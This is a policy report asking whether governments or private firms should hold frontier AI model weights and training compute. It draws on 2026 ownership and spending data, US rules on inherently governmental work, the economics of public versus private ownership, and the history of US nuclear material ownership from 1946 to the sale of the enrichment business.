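# Should states or private developers hold frontier AI model weights and training compute?

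## What does it mean to hold a frontier model, and who holds them now?

A frontier AI model is an AI system among the most capable of its time. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and a few other private companies build these models with investors' money in commercial data centres. As the models have become more useful for hacking, and possibly for designing biological weapons, some officials and researchers have begun to ask whether the state should hold them instead. Governments have faced similar choices about other dangerous capabilities, and they kept some in plants staffed by public employees, hired contractors to run others, and left many with private firms under conditions.

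Comparing those precedents with AI requires being clear about what is held. A frontier developer has two quite different assets, model weights and training compute, and "holding" either can mean several things.

### Weights and compute

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights, which start out more or less random. During training, computers run enormous amounts of text and other data through the model, measure the error in its output, and adjust each number slightly to reduce that error. After enough adjustments, the numbers encode the model's abilities. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can then run the model without help from the company that trained it, and copying the weights leaves the original in place.

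Training compute means the chips, data centres and power used to train a model. Nobody can copy a data centre like a file, or move it once it is built. A large one takes years to build and can draw as much electricity as a city.

Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, uses chips to produce answers and leaves the weights fixed. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cost of inference grows with the number of users, while the cost of training does not depend on it. The developer pays for training up front. The paper projected that the leading training run would cost about $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028.

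Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to accounts it published that October before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at most 27% of this went to serving customers, down from 44% a year earlier, and that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. The $5.93 billion includes failed experiments as well as final training runs, so it overstates the cost of a single model.

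The same chips can train models and run them. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so a law putting "training clusters" under public ownership would need a way to identify them.

### Four rights

Lawyers and engineers mean different things when they ask who "has" a model, and it helps to split the question into four rights.

- **Title** is legal ownership.
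- **Custody** is physical or technical possession, along with the duty to guard the thing.
- **Operation** is the day-to-day running of a plant, a cluster or a model.
- **Release authority** is the power to decide who may use a model, when and for what.

Different parties can hold title, custody, operation and release authority, as when a painting is on loan. The collector keeps title, the museum has custody and runs the gallery, and the loan agreement may let the collector forbid a tour abroad. Unlike a painting, weights can be copied perfectly, so several parties can have custody at the same time. A thief who steals the file gets custody without title, and he can also operate the model if he has the chips. For compute, release authority is the power to decide who may train on the cluster and what they may train.

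### Three kinds of plant

The US government already has names for the main ways of dividing such rights over factories and laboratories. In a government-owned, government-operated (GOGO) facility, such as the Army's Rock Island Arsenal, public employees do the work. In a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) facility, the state owns the site and machinery, and a private body supplies the managers and workforce. Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, works this way, under a model that the United States built up during the Second World War. The factories of most defence companies are contractor-owned and contractor-operated (COCO).

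| Type of plant | Title | Custody | Operation | Release authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-run plant (GOGO) | State | State | Public employees | State |
| Contractor-run state plant (GOCO) | State | Contractor, on the state's behalf | Contractor | State |
| Private plant (COCO) | Firm | Firm | Firm | Firm, within the limits of law and contract |

The labels cover only title and operation. The custody and release columns show the usual arrangement, and most of the argument about AI is about custody and release. A private plant that needs a government licence for every sale is still a COCO plant, though its owner has lost much of the power people associate with ownership. The scheme also assumes a single private party, but frontier AI often involves at least two.

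### One model, two companies

Anthropic, for example, develops Claude Fable 5.1, and customers can use the model through Bedrock. Bedrock, which rents out models from several developers, is a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

According to AWS's *Data protection*, when a developer delivers a model, AWS makes a "deep copy" of the developer's software and puts it into accounts that AWS owns and runs, one for each developer in each region where Bedrock operates. The developer has no access to these accounts, so it cannot read the logs, the customers' prompts or the model's answers.

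So AWS has custody of the copies on Bedrock and operates them, while Anthropic presumably keeps copies of its own. AWS is less explicit about who owns the weights, but it describes delivery and copying and never mentions a sale, which suggests that Anthropic still owns them.

Release authority lies mostly with Anthropic, which decides whether to hand a model over and on what terms. AWS's *Data retention* states that some unnamed developers make human review of customers' traffic by AWS a condition of access to their models. The terms differ by developer. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS retains all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but for most OpenAI models it retains only traffic flagged by an automated filter.

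These terms can change quickly. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that in June 2026, customers who wanted Fable 5 had to let AWS send their prompts and the model's outputs to Anthropic, where staff could review them. With every earlier model on Bedrock, that material had stayed inside AWS. AWS now labels the sharing mode "legacy". For at least some weeks, then, the developer had contractual access to prompts and outputs from a system it neither possessed nor ran.

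Ownership and control also diverge within Anthropic, which has the authority to release its models. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, which can elect and remove a majority of the board. A company formed by the co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. The strategic business partners that have invested mostly hold non-voting shares. If Amazon and Google, both investors, hold shares of this class, they own part of Anthropic but have little formal say in what it releases.

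The company that holds a model's weights may not own the computers it runs on. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, lists SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. Colossus 1 is a large cluster that held the size record in early 2025. Anthropic chooses what to run there, but SpaceXAI could give the capacity to someone else when the contract ends. A government that took ownership of Anthropic's weights would not acquire any of the data centers they run in.

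### Who owns the weights and the clusters in late 2026

Among American developers, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI own both their models and very large clusters, while Anthropic and OpenAI own their models but depend heavily on other companies' hardware. OpenAI's main building programme, Stargate, is a joint venture with the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Quartz (2026) put its planned capacity at about seven gigawatts. Microsoft and Amazon matter mainly because they host other companies' models, though both also sell AI products.

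*Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell compute to Anthropic, resell Claude and compete with the company. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and may learn things about its business that help them compete (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic has still committed to buying from them for years. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that, under an amended version of the filing, the company must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, even for capacity it doesn't use. A further deal with SpaceXAI could cost up to $120.5 billion into 2029.

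Forlini puts Anthropic's total spending commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion. A New York Times tally, cited in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), reaches $807 billion because it includes agreements whose final cost depends on conditions such as how much capacity the suppliers deliver. The lower range is the safer guide to what the company has bound itself to spend.

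Anthropic also plans to lease data-centre compute from outside partners under a programme called Anthropic Direct. Forlini reports that the partners will secure the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, and that Anthropic will pay them $125.2 billion in rent over five years. The programme should make Anthropic less dependent on its competitors and give it better terms, but the company will still be more a tenant than an owner.

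Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft provide most of the money for the clusters. They spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Quartz. In January they planned to spend at least $640 billion in 2026, and after first-quarter earnings the Financial Times put their plans at about $725 billion. Amazon and Google then raised their plans again. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total at the end of October at $720–740 billion: $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. Microsoft had just cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Capital spending covers everything these companies build, including Amazon's warehouses, so these figures are upper bounds on what they put into AI.

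This spending buys campuses that can draw as much power as a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks sites by the electricity that their computing hardware can draw. In early November the largest was the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at about 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene at about 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should overtake all of them in 2028, at about 2,263 megawatts. Epoch AI works from satellite images, permits and company statements, and estimates that 80% of its figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, a margin much larger than New Carlisle's lead over Colossus 2.

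National shares are harder to estimate, and the figures go out of date quickly. Abecassis and colleagues, writing in November 2025, estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Their count for October 2025, in units of Nvidia's H100 chip, was 1,079,000 for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the rest of the G7 together. Yet Epoch AI's record of the largest single sites lists New Carlisle at roughly 300,000 of the same units by June 2025, more than the whole Chinese total. Probably compute really is that concentrated and the national tally also misses a lot of it. The American lead looks secure even if the exact percentages look unreliable. These percentages measure where compute is located or which country's firms control it, not how much governments hold. All the largest sites on Epoch AI's list belong to private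 projects.

### Nationalization and control

Nationalization, in the strict sense, is the transfer of ownership of a company or its assets to the state. People use the word more loosely in public debate, for almost any strong government role. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, AI governance researchers at Convergence Analysis, think the United States is more likely to increase its control over private developers one measure at a time, without taking ownership, and proposed the term "soft nationalization" for this. The measures might include closer monitoring, security rules, customer vetting or a government voice in management.

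They mainly argue that owning frontier AI differs from controlling it. In their view, the US government wants only certain kinds of control, mostly over uses that bear on national security, and can get them without the legal and political trouble of buying or seizing some of the largest companies in the world. This forecast may be wrong, because it relies on those obstacles continuing to matter. A government that came to see AI as a threat to the country's survival might override them, or impose so many controls that full nationalization would make little practical difference. But the distinction between owning and controlling is valid even if the forecast fails.

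The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recasts the question as one of custody, release authority, access and decision rights, with formal seizure at the far end of a range. It also includes the cloud host, which the usual framing of state against company leaves out. In June 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, reportedly after AWS had alerted officials to a way around the model's safeguards. AWS thus influenced a release without holding title to the model or formal release authority, apparently because it was running the model and could see a problem.

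The government had exercised release authority over a model it did not own. A state could just as easily own a large part of a developer and have almost no say over what it released, if it bought non-voting shares like those Anthropic's partners hold.

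## What tests do law and economics offer for choosing a public or a private owner?

A government that can control a model without owning it still has to decide which of the four rights it needs to hold itself. The United States has general rules for dividing work between public employees and private firms, covering tasks as different as arresting people and repairing tanks. Most of these rules concern who does a job or what it costs, and danger is rarely a factor. Economists have studied the more basic question of when ownership makes a difference.

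### Work that only public employees may do

The US *Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998* (FAIR Act) defines a function as "inherently governmental" if it is "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. These functions include binding the United States by contract or regulation, protecting its interests by military or diplomatic action, and exercising ultimate control over the use of federal property. The definition normally excludes advice to officials and routine internal services, such as building security and warehousing.

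The Act's practical purpose was to find work that the government could move to the private sector. Every year, agencies must list the activities their employees perform that are not inherently governmental, and companies or unions can challenge the list.

The definition is too general to settle borderline cases. *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011), issued by the Office of Federal Procurement Policy in the White House budget office, therefore gave agencies two tests. A function that meets either one is inherently governmental. The first is whether the function by its nature uses the state's sovereign power, as arresting someone or sentencing them to prison does, however little discretion the official has. The second is whether the function involves too much discretion to give to a contractor. A contractor may choose between courses of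 action on the government's behalf only if existing rules set out the acceptable choices and officials can review and overrule the decision. The letter gives the example of providing security in a volatile place. If officials cannot foresee what the guards will face, they cannot write down what the guards may do, so the job may have to go to public employees.

The letter also classifies combat and the direction of intelligence operations as inherently governmental. Constructing buildings that foreign governments cannot bug is only "closely associated" with such functions, so a contractor may do it under closer supervision. Contractors may also perform "critical functions", on which an agency's mission depends, but the agency must keep enough expertise of its own to supervise them and to continue the work if a contractor defaults. The first printing addressed only civilian agencies, and the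 Office of Federal Procurement Policy (2012) corrected it to cover all executive departments, including the military ones.

Some people who commented on the draft proposed a further test, which would reserve for government any function where private performance could create serious risks because the government would struggle to control the contractor. The office rejected this "principal-agent" test, saying it would pick out much the same functions and cause confusion. That seems a loss where dangerous technology is concerned, since a contractor can do great damage without exercising any official authority.

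Even with the extra test, the rule would be narrow. It governs work that the government does or pays for, so it doesn't cover a company that builds something dangerous for its own customers, as AI developers do. It also concerns who does the work and doesn't settle who owns the facility. A contractor can run a state-owned laboratory such as Los Alamos as long as officials keep the final say. The letter is also only guidance, which nobody can enforce in court.

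### Cost comparisons, arsenals and depots

For work outside the reserved category, the main question is cost. The budget office's Circular A-76 sets out how an agency's own staff can compete against private companies for work that the staff already do. The White House's page on *The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act (FAIR), P.L. 105-270* dates the revised circular to May 2003. The FAIR Act also requires cost comparisons to be realistic and complete, so an agency has to count the costs of quality checks, contractor supervision, liability insurance and its own staff's pensions.

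In 2009, Congress barred agencies from starting new A-76 competitions, and it renewed the ban for well over a decade, so the circular has mattered less in practice than its formal status suggests. Its method also works only for things that have a price. An agency can add an inspector's wages to a private bid, but it has no good way to put a price on a disaster that the inspector would miss.

The Arsenal Act favors public production. Under the U.S. Code's *Factories and arsenals*, the Secretary of the Army "shall" have the Army's supplies made in government-owned factories or arsenals, so far as these can make them "on an economical basis". The Act is now section 7532 of title 10 (U.S. Code, 2022), but older writing cites it as section 4532, its number until Congress changed it in 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *The Arsenal Act* describes a version that also let the Secretary abolish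 any arsenal he thought unnecessary. That power is no longer in the text, which Congress amended in 2014.

The preference is weaker than it looks, because a Secretary who finds the arsenals too expensive can buy elsewhere, and the section does not define "economical". It also does not single out dangerous or secret supplies, so the same rule covers boots and artillery shells. Congress did not extend the preference to the Air Force, whose Secretary "may" use government factories on the same terms under the U.S. Code's *Factories, arsenals, and depots*.

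Military depots, which overhaul tanks, ships and aircraft, have their own rules, and the FAIR Act exempts their heavy repair work. Under the core-logistics rule (section 2464 of title 10), the Defense Department must keep a repair capability that the government owns and operates, so that skilled people and equipment are ready for a mobilization or other emergency. Under the 50/50 rule (section 2466), a military department may spend no more than half of its annual depot-maintenance money on contractors.

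These depot rules are the only ones here built around wartime need. They can require the government to keep workshops that would lose a cost comparison in peacetime, because nobody can build a trained workforce in the first week of a war. But the one-half threshold is a crude measure, since a department could meet it and still have no one who can repair the aircraft it needs most.

### When ownership matters

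None of these rules explains why a private owner would behave differently from a public one. The standard economic account is Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997). They argue that if a contract could cover every situation, ownership would make no difference, because the government could give a company the same instructions it would give an employee and get the same result. But real contracts have gaps, and the owner decides what to do in situations the contract doesn't cover. Economists call this power "residual control rights".

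The model has one manager, who runs a facility such as a prison and can put effort into cutting costs and into improving quality. Effort *e* on cutting costs saves *c(e)* but lowers the quality of the service by *b(e)*. Effort *i* on improving quality is worth *β(i)* after the cost of the improvement. The manager and the government can both see the cuts and improvements, but neither could prove them to a court, so the contract cannot reward the improvements or forbid the cuts. Once the manager has ideas for cuts and improvements, the two sides bargain and split the gains from agreement equally.

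A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone. He keeps the whole saving and ignores the harm, which falls on the public. To earn anything from better quality, though, he has to persuade the government to pay for it, and bargaining gives him half its value. He therefore maximizes

*c(e) + β(i)/2 − e − i*.

A public employee needs permission for both kinds of change. The government will not approve a saving without considering the harm, so the harm enters the bargain. But the government can also replace the employee and keep using part of what he came up with. The letter λ stands for the share of the gains that would be lost without him, and he gets half of that share. He maximizes

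*(λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i*.

The socially optimal levels of *e* and *i* maximize *c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i*, but neither manager chooses them. The private owner cuts costs too much and improves quality too little, while the public employee does too little of both. In this model, private provision always costs less than public provision, but its quality may be better or worse.

The table compares a case where cost-cutting does serious harm (*b* = 1.8√*e*) with one where it does little (*b* = 0.4√*e*). Both cases assume that *c* = 2√*e*, *β* = 2√*i* and λ = 0.5. The last column gives society's gain over the basic service, net of the manager's effort.

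| Harm from cost-cutting | Who decides | Effort on costs (*e*) | Effort on quality (*i*) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, 1.8√*e* | Private owner | 1 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| | Public employee | 0.0006 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| | Ideal | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 |
| Slight, 0.4√*e* | Private owner | 1 | 0.25 | 1.35 |
| | Public employee | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| | Ideal | 0.64 | 1 | 1.64 |

The private owner ignores the harm to the public, so he makes the same changes and saves 2 in both cases. He is the better choice when the harm is 0.4, but when it is 1.8 his changes leave society slightly worse off than the basic service would. The public employee barely cuts costs, which is wasteful when the harm is 0.4 and nearly right when it is 1.8. With these functions, public ownership becomes the better choice once the harm exceeds about 1.25√*e*, or roughly 63% of the saving.

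Hart and colleagues assume that harm grows at least in proportion to effort. The square roots here make it grow more slowly, which keeps the arithmetic simple and doesn't change the two incentives. Hart and colleagues also rule out harm that grows faster than the saving, though they note that this case is easy to analyse. This second assumption matters more for dangerous technology. If *b* = 3√*e*, the private owner still chooses *e* = 1 and society loses 1.25, while the public employee makes no cuts and the net gain stays at 0.44. The model sets no limit on society's loss as *b* grows.

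### From prisons to nuclear weapons

The model's results for real services mostly match what governments do. Hart and colleagues think private firms should collect garbage, since a careless crew does little lasting damage. They also favour private weapons production, because a buyer can write performance requirements into the contract and invention matters a lot in weapons design.

The same theory can favour private manufacture of nuclear weapons but public ownership of the finished stockpile. A private owner could withhold the weapons in an emergency, or even threaten the country with them, until the government paid. Economists call this "hold-up". A general on the public payroll could try the same thing, and coups do happen. But a government can dismiss a general it merely suspects, whereas with a private owner it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, and by then it might be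 too late.

Prisons are the paper's main test, but the evidence on them is weaker than the theory. Private prisons cost perhaps 10% less, mostly because they paid guards less. In a fifteen-month comparison in Tennessee, the private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51. The state still rated all three very good and warned that they might not count injuries the same way.

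The failure of an immigration detention centre in New Jersey fits more closely. The operator, ESMOR, won the contract with a low bid that assumed low wages, and the contract let it hire former warehouse guards. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. But ESMOR also broke explicit terms on training, and the immigration service did not do what it could to enforce them. So part of the failure came from weak supervision, which a better contract would not have fixed.

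Volokh took a more favourable view of private prisons, finding reason to be "cautiously pleased" with both their cost and quality in a review with prison figures up to 2000. Comparing a few prisons of each kind cannot settle whether public or private prisons are better, and none of these studies shows that the model's harm term is large for prisons in general.

### What the model leaves out

Hart and colleagues first model an honest government that wants what the public wants, then relax that assumption. A corrupt politician prefers to privatize because a private buyer will pay a larger bribe. The buyer of a prison can expect about half the surplus from later bargaining, so he will pay up to that amount, while a would-be warden who could lose his job the next day will pay nothing. A politician who wants to reward loyal unions, by contrast, prefers to keep the work in-house. Applying the model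 to a particular government therefore requires knowing whether corruption or patronage is more common there.

It also omits competition. If customers could judge quality and go elsewhere, a private owner would lose money by letting quality fall, and the argument for public ownership would largely disappear. Competition helps with schools, but much less with harms to people who never bought the service.

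For the arrangements in this report, the model's biggest limitation is that it has only one kind of owner. Hart and colleagues say in a footnote that the right to use a facility may matter more than legal title, and that a company with a contract to run a state prison holds the residual control rights while the contract lasts. They then treat the right to use and legal title as the same. On that reading, a contractor-run state plant behaves like a private one until the contract ends, and the state gains little by taking title if the contract gives the operator broad discretion. Another footnote treats regulation as a kind of incomplete contract, so the same gaps can arise when a firm owns its plant and works under a licence.

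### Probity

Hart and colleagues treat the weak incentives of public employees as a drawback. Oliver Williamson, an economist who studied why some transactions happen inside organizations and others in markets, saw a use for them. In *Public and Private Bureaucracies* (1999), he asked why governments rely so heavily on bureaucracy when most people consider it inefficient, and concluded that it suits some transactions but not others. He focused on "sovereign" tasks, especially foreign affairs.

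Williamson argued that these tasks need probity. *Williamson (1999)*, a set of reading notes on the article, quotes his definition of it as "the loyalty and rectitude with which the foreign affairs transaction is discharged". An earlier version of the notes, from 2010, summarizes how he thought a public bureau secures probity: pay depends little on results, staff follow procedure meticulously, and they stay in their jobs for a long time. An ambassador on commission would have a reason to sign bad treaties, while one with a salary and a long career ahead has less to gain from a quick deal and more to lose from a disloyal one. Williamson accepted that such a bureau costs more and adapts slowly, but thought the extra expense almost irrelevant for this kind of work.

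Deciding which tasks are of this kind is difficult. Dagdeviren and Robertson, in *A Critical Assessment of Transaction Cost Theory and Governance of Public Services*, object that the framework is underdeveloped and could support any form of governance. They also argue that it applies poorly to services such as water supply because it deals mostly with sovereign administration. *Governance as integrity* (2019) tests the theory on internal oversight at the United Nations and treats independence as a requirement separate from probity. The distinction is useful because an official's loyalty to his superiors can keep him from reporting their wrongdoing.

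The complaint that the theory fits everything is reasonable, and it also applies to Hart and colleagues. They assume a harm that no court can verify, so anyone who already prefers public ownership can suppose that it is large. Probity is just as easy to assert, though public employees sometimes sell secrets, and a company can also vet its staff and pay them flat salaries. Both theories are safer to apply to facts an outsider can check, such as who can dismiss the people in charge and who else pays them.

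### Six criteria

The rules and theories above yield six questions to ask about any case, beginning with nuclear materials. They are best asked separately about title, custody, operation and release authority, since the answers may differ.

1. Unverifiable harm: could the holder save money or time in ways that endanger the public and that no contract or inspector would catch? The larger the possible harm, the stronger the case for a public holder.
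2. Need for innovation: how much of the value depends on new ideas, and would public employees get enough reward for having them? Heavy dependence favours private firms.
3. Specificity of the asset: how much value would it lose in another use or with another owner? If the state has no substitute, a private owner can raise the price whenever circumstances change.
4. Surge capacity: would the state suddenly need far more in an emergency, and could it rely on a contract to get it? If it could not, the state has reason to keep some capacity of its own, as it does with the depots.
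5. Cost: which holder is cheaper once the bill includes supervision, insurance and pensions? This should decide the matter only when the other answers are close.
6. Loyalty: must the holder put the state's interest first when nobody is watching, and do its pay, its other customers or its owners give it reasons not to? Strong reasons of that kind favour public employees on long careers.

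## Why were nuclear materials made state property, and why was part of that ownership given up?

Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the civilian power industry handles similar materials. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that weapons and reactors use. Enrichment raises that share to 3–5% for power reactors and above 90% for weapons. Plutonium forms inside reactors as they run. Congress therefore had to decide how much of the nuclear industry private companies could own, since the industry could be useful but could also supply material for a bomb. In 1946 it let them own almost nothing, and it loosened the rules in stages over the next half-century.

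### 1946: the state takes title

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave ownership of all fissionable material to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. Previous owners received compensation, and the Commission could let them keep possession of the material. The Commission also became the sole owner of every plant that produced fissionable material, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Contractors could run the Commission's plants if they accepted frequent inspections.

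Controls were looser on materials further from a finished weapon. A company could own uranium ore, but needed a licence to transfer it after mining. Even the Commission could make weapons only with the President's consent, which had to be renewed at least once a year.

Congress explained in the Act's opening section that the bomb's military importance was evident, but that nobody could yet tell how civilian atomic energy would affect society. It therefore put defence first and expected to revise the law as it learned more. Public ownership was also unusually easy to arrange. The Army's wartime Manhattan Project had built the industry with public money, so the Act mostly moved property from one part of the government to another.

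The main fight was over whether soldiers or civilians should run the programme. Scientists campaigned against an early bill that gave officers a large role, and Senator Brien McMahon's civilian version won. Some members of the House also attacked the patent rules as socialism. The Act cancelled, with compensation, patents useful only for making fissionable material or weapons, and required inventors in these fields to report their discoveries to the Commission.

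Knowledge needed a different kind of control because the government could not take physical possession of it. The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Information stayed in the category until the Commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the start, without an official having to classify it. Contractors and licensees could not give employees access to the data until the FBI had investigated those employees. Anyone who passed the data on with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

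The courts have never settled how far this rule binds a private citizen who works out a secret alone. In 1979 the government obtained a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information.

The Act allowed licences for civilian uses of atomic energy, but not for any activity that also produced fissionable material. An ordinary uranium reactor always makes some plutonium, so a company could not own a working power reactor except for research.

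### 1954: private reactors, public fuel

In February 1954, President Eisenhower asked Congress to permit private reactors under licence and to relax the limits on owning or leasing fissionable material. In his message, quoted in *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace* (Davis, 2013), he said that economic nuclear power had seemed very remote in 1946 but was now "clearly in sight". Companies were already studying reactor designs, largely at their own expense, and he thought they would do much more if they could invest in reactors.

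The U.S. Congress, in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, allowed private reactors but not private ownership of their fuel, which the Act called "special nuclear material". Congress found that government ownership of the fuel was "essential to the common defense and security". The Commission would supply fuel to licensed companies and could take it back in a war or national emergency. It could not supply fuel on terms that let a company build a weapon. A commercial reactor licence could last up to forty years, and foreign-controlled companies could not hold one.

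The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 drew objections from opposite sides. Roger Jones, an official in the Bureau of the Budget, thought Congress had kept too much state ownership. According to the Eisenhower Foundation's *Budget Bureau Reviews the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, he warned that the Commission would have to buy the plutonium made in private reactors, perhaps at great expense over many years, but he still advised Eisenhower to sign. Supporters of public power feared that private utilities would profit from a technology taxpayers had funded. They won a preference for public bodies and cooperatives when the Commission sold electricity from its own reactors. In *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, Eisenhower (1954) replied that the law would eventually relieve taxpayers of the "enormous cost" of the commercial side of atomic energy.

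Eisenhower worried that a few companies that had learned the technology as government contractors might use patents to shut out everyone else. He proposed that for at least five years, owners of essential patents should have to license them to others.

Leasing became a large programme. Eisenhower set aside a further 30,000 kilograms of uranium-235 for lease to American licensees, mostly for power reactors (American Presidency Project). But a licence could also limit who held the fuel, how they stored it and what they did with it, and Congress never explained what government ownership added. The clearest practical difference was that the government had to pay for the material it owned.

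### 1964: private title to the fuel

Ten years later, in the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act, the U.S. Congress (1964) deleted its finding that state title was essential, repealed the section that enforced state title, and let companies own fuel under licence. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called mandatory state title "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". He said the bill had complete bipartisan support, so the objection that prevailed in 1954 had apparently faded.

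To move the industry off public supply, the Act allowed the Commission to provide fuel to power-reactor operators after 1970 only by selling it, and required existing leases to end by mid-1973. It also ended the Commission's guaranteed purchases of plutonium from private reactors at the end of 1970, which addressed the cost Jones had feared. From 1969, power companies could pay the Commission to enrich their own uranium at its plants.

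The government kept most of its control over the material when it allowed private ownership. A company still needed a licence to own, possess, transfer, import or export it, and the Commission had to refuse a licence if it judged that granting one would harm national security or put public health at unreasonable risk. Congress also explicitly authorised the Commission to requisition fuel, with compensation.

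### Inspection, accounting and insurance

Private entry worked partly because inspectors can check nuclear fuel. The 1954 Act created an Inspection Division to monitor licensees, contractors and the Commission's own staff. Under material accounting, a plant measures what comes in, what goes out and what remains, and it has to explain any difference. Small losses are normal because uranium sticks to pipes and ends up in waste, so thefts of a little at a time could go undetected within the measurement error.

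At first the Commission relied heavily on charging companies for lost material to make them careful. In 1965 it found that NUMEC, a private fuel company in Pennsylvania, could not account for roughly 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for several bombs. Much of the material NUMEC handled belonged to the government. The company paid for the loss, but investigators never established whether someone had stolen the uranium or the plant had lost it in processing. Government ownership had not protected the material, and charging for losses was a poor substitute for keeping track of it. The Commission afterwards tightened its rules on accounting and guarding.

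The risk of liability for accidents also deterred most companies from building reactors. The 1954 Act required companies that received the government's fuel to protect the government from any damages arising from its use. A Commission study in 1957 estimated that a very bad reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, but private insurers together would cover only $60 million per reactor.

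Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act on September 2, 1957. Reactor owners had to buy all the private insurance they could get. The government promised another $500 million per accident, and the law capped total liability at the sum, $560 million. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with a pool to which every reactor owner must contribute after a serious accident. The pool and private insurance now provide about $16 billion, and Congress has extended the scheme to 2065.

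Critics call the cap a subsidy, and they are right that it leaves part of the risk with the public and weakens an owner's reason to prevent the worst accidents. Defenders answer that there would have been no private reactors in the 1950s without it, which is probably also right, because nobody but the state would take on that part of the risk.

Where no such arrangement existed, the public could still end up paying. In *Statement by the President on the First Privately Owned Facility*, Johnson praised a plant that would recover unburned fuel from spent reactor fuel, because private capital had saved the government money. The plant, in West Valley, New York, operated from 1966 to 1972. Its owner then withdrew, leaving about 600,000 gallons of highly radioactive liquid waste. In 1980 Congress agreed to pay 90% of the cost of the main clean-up.

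### Promoter and regulator

The Commission was supposed to make private nuclear power succeed while protecting the public from it. This conflict was present in the 1954 Act, which required the Commission to regulate research and demonstration reactors only by the "minimum amount" that its safety and security duties allowed. Until 1970 the Commission licensed power reactors under that provision, as if they were still experimental. It also designed reactors, supplied their fuel and bought their plutonium, so a strict safety ruling could damage its own programme.

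In 1961 the Commission put its regulatory staff under a separate director, but the regulators and the rest of the staff still answered to the same five commissioners. Confidence in the Commission fell further in 1972 and 1973, when some of its own experts testified that they doubted the emergency cooling systems meant to prevent a meltdown. After the oil embargo of 1973, the White House also wanted a single agency for energy research.

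The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and gave civilian licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Research, enrichment and weapons production went to a second agency, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977. The NRC regulated private industry much more fully than the state's own plants. It did not license the weapons complex, where the department continued to set and enforce most of its own safety rules.

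### Selling the enrichment business

The state held on to enrichment longest. By the 1980s the government's enrichment plants at Paducah, Kentucky, and near Portsmouth, Ohio, were losing customers to European competitors. In 1992 Congress created the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), a company wholly owned by the government, to run the business commercially and prepare it for sale.

*Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, describes a February 1993 agreement by the United States to buy 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian weapons over twenty years, for about $12 billion. Russia would dilute the uranium to reactor grade before shipping it. USEC became the government's agent for the purchase and resold the material to power companies.

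This gave USEC two conflicting roles. The more Russian uranium it bought, the less work its own plants had. As a public corporation, it could have accepted lower profits for the sake of disarmament, but as a private company it would have to justify them to its shareholders.

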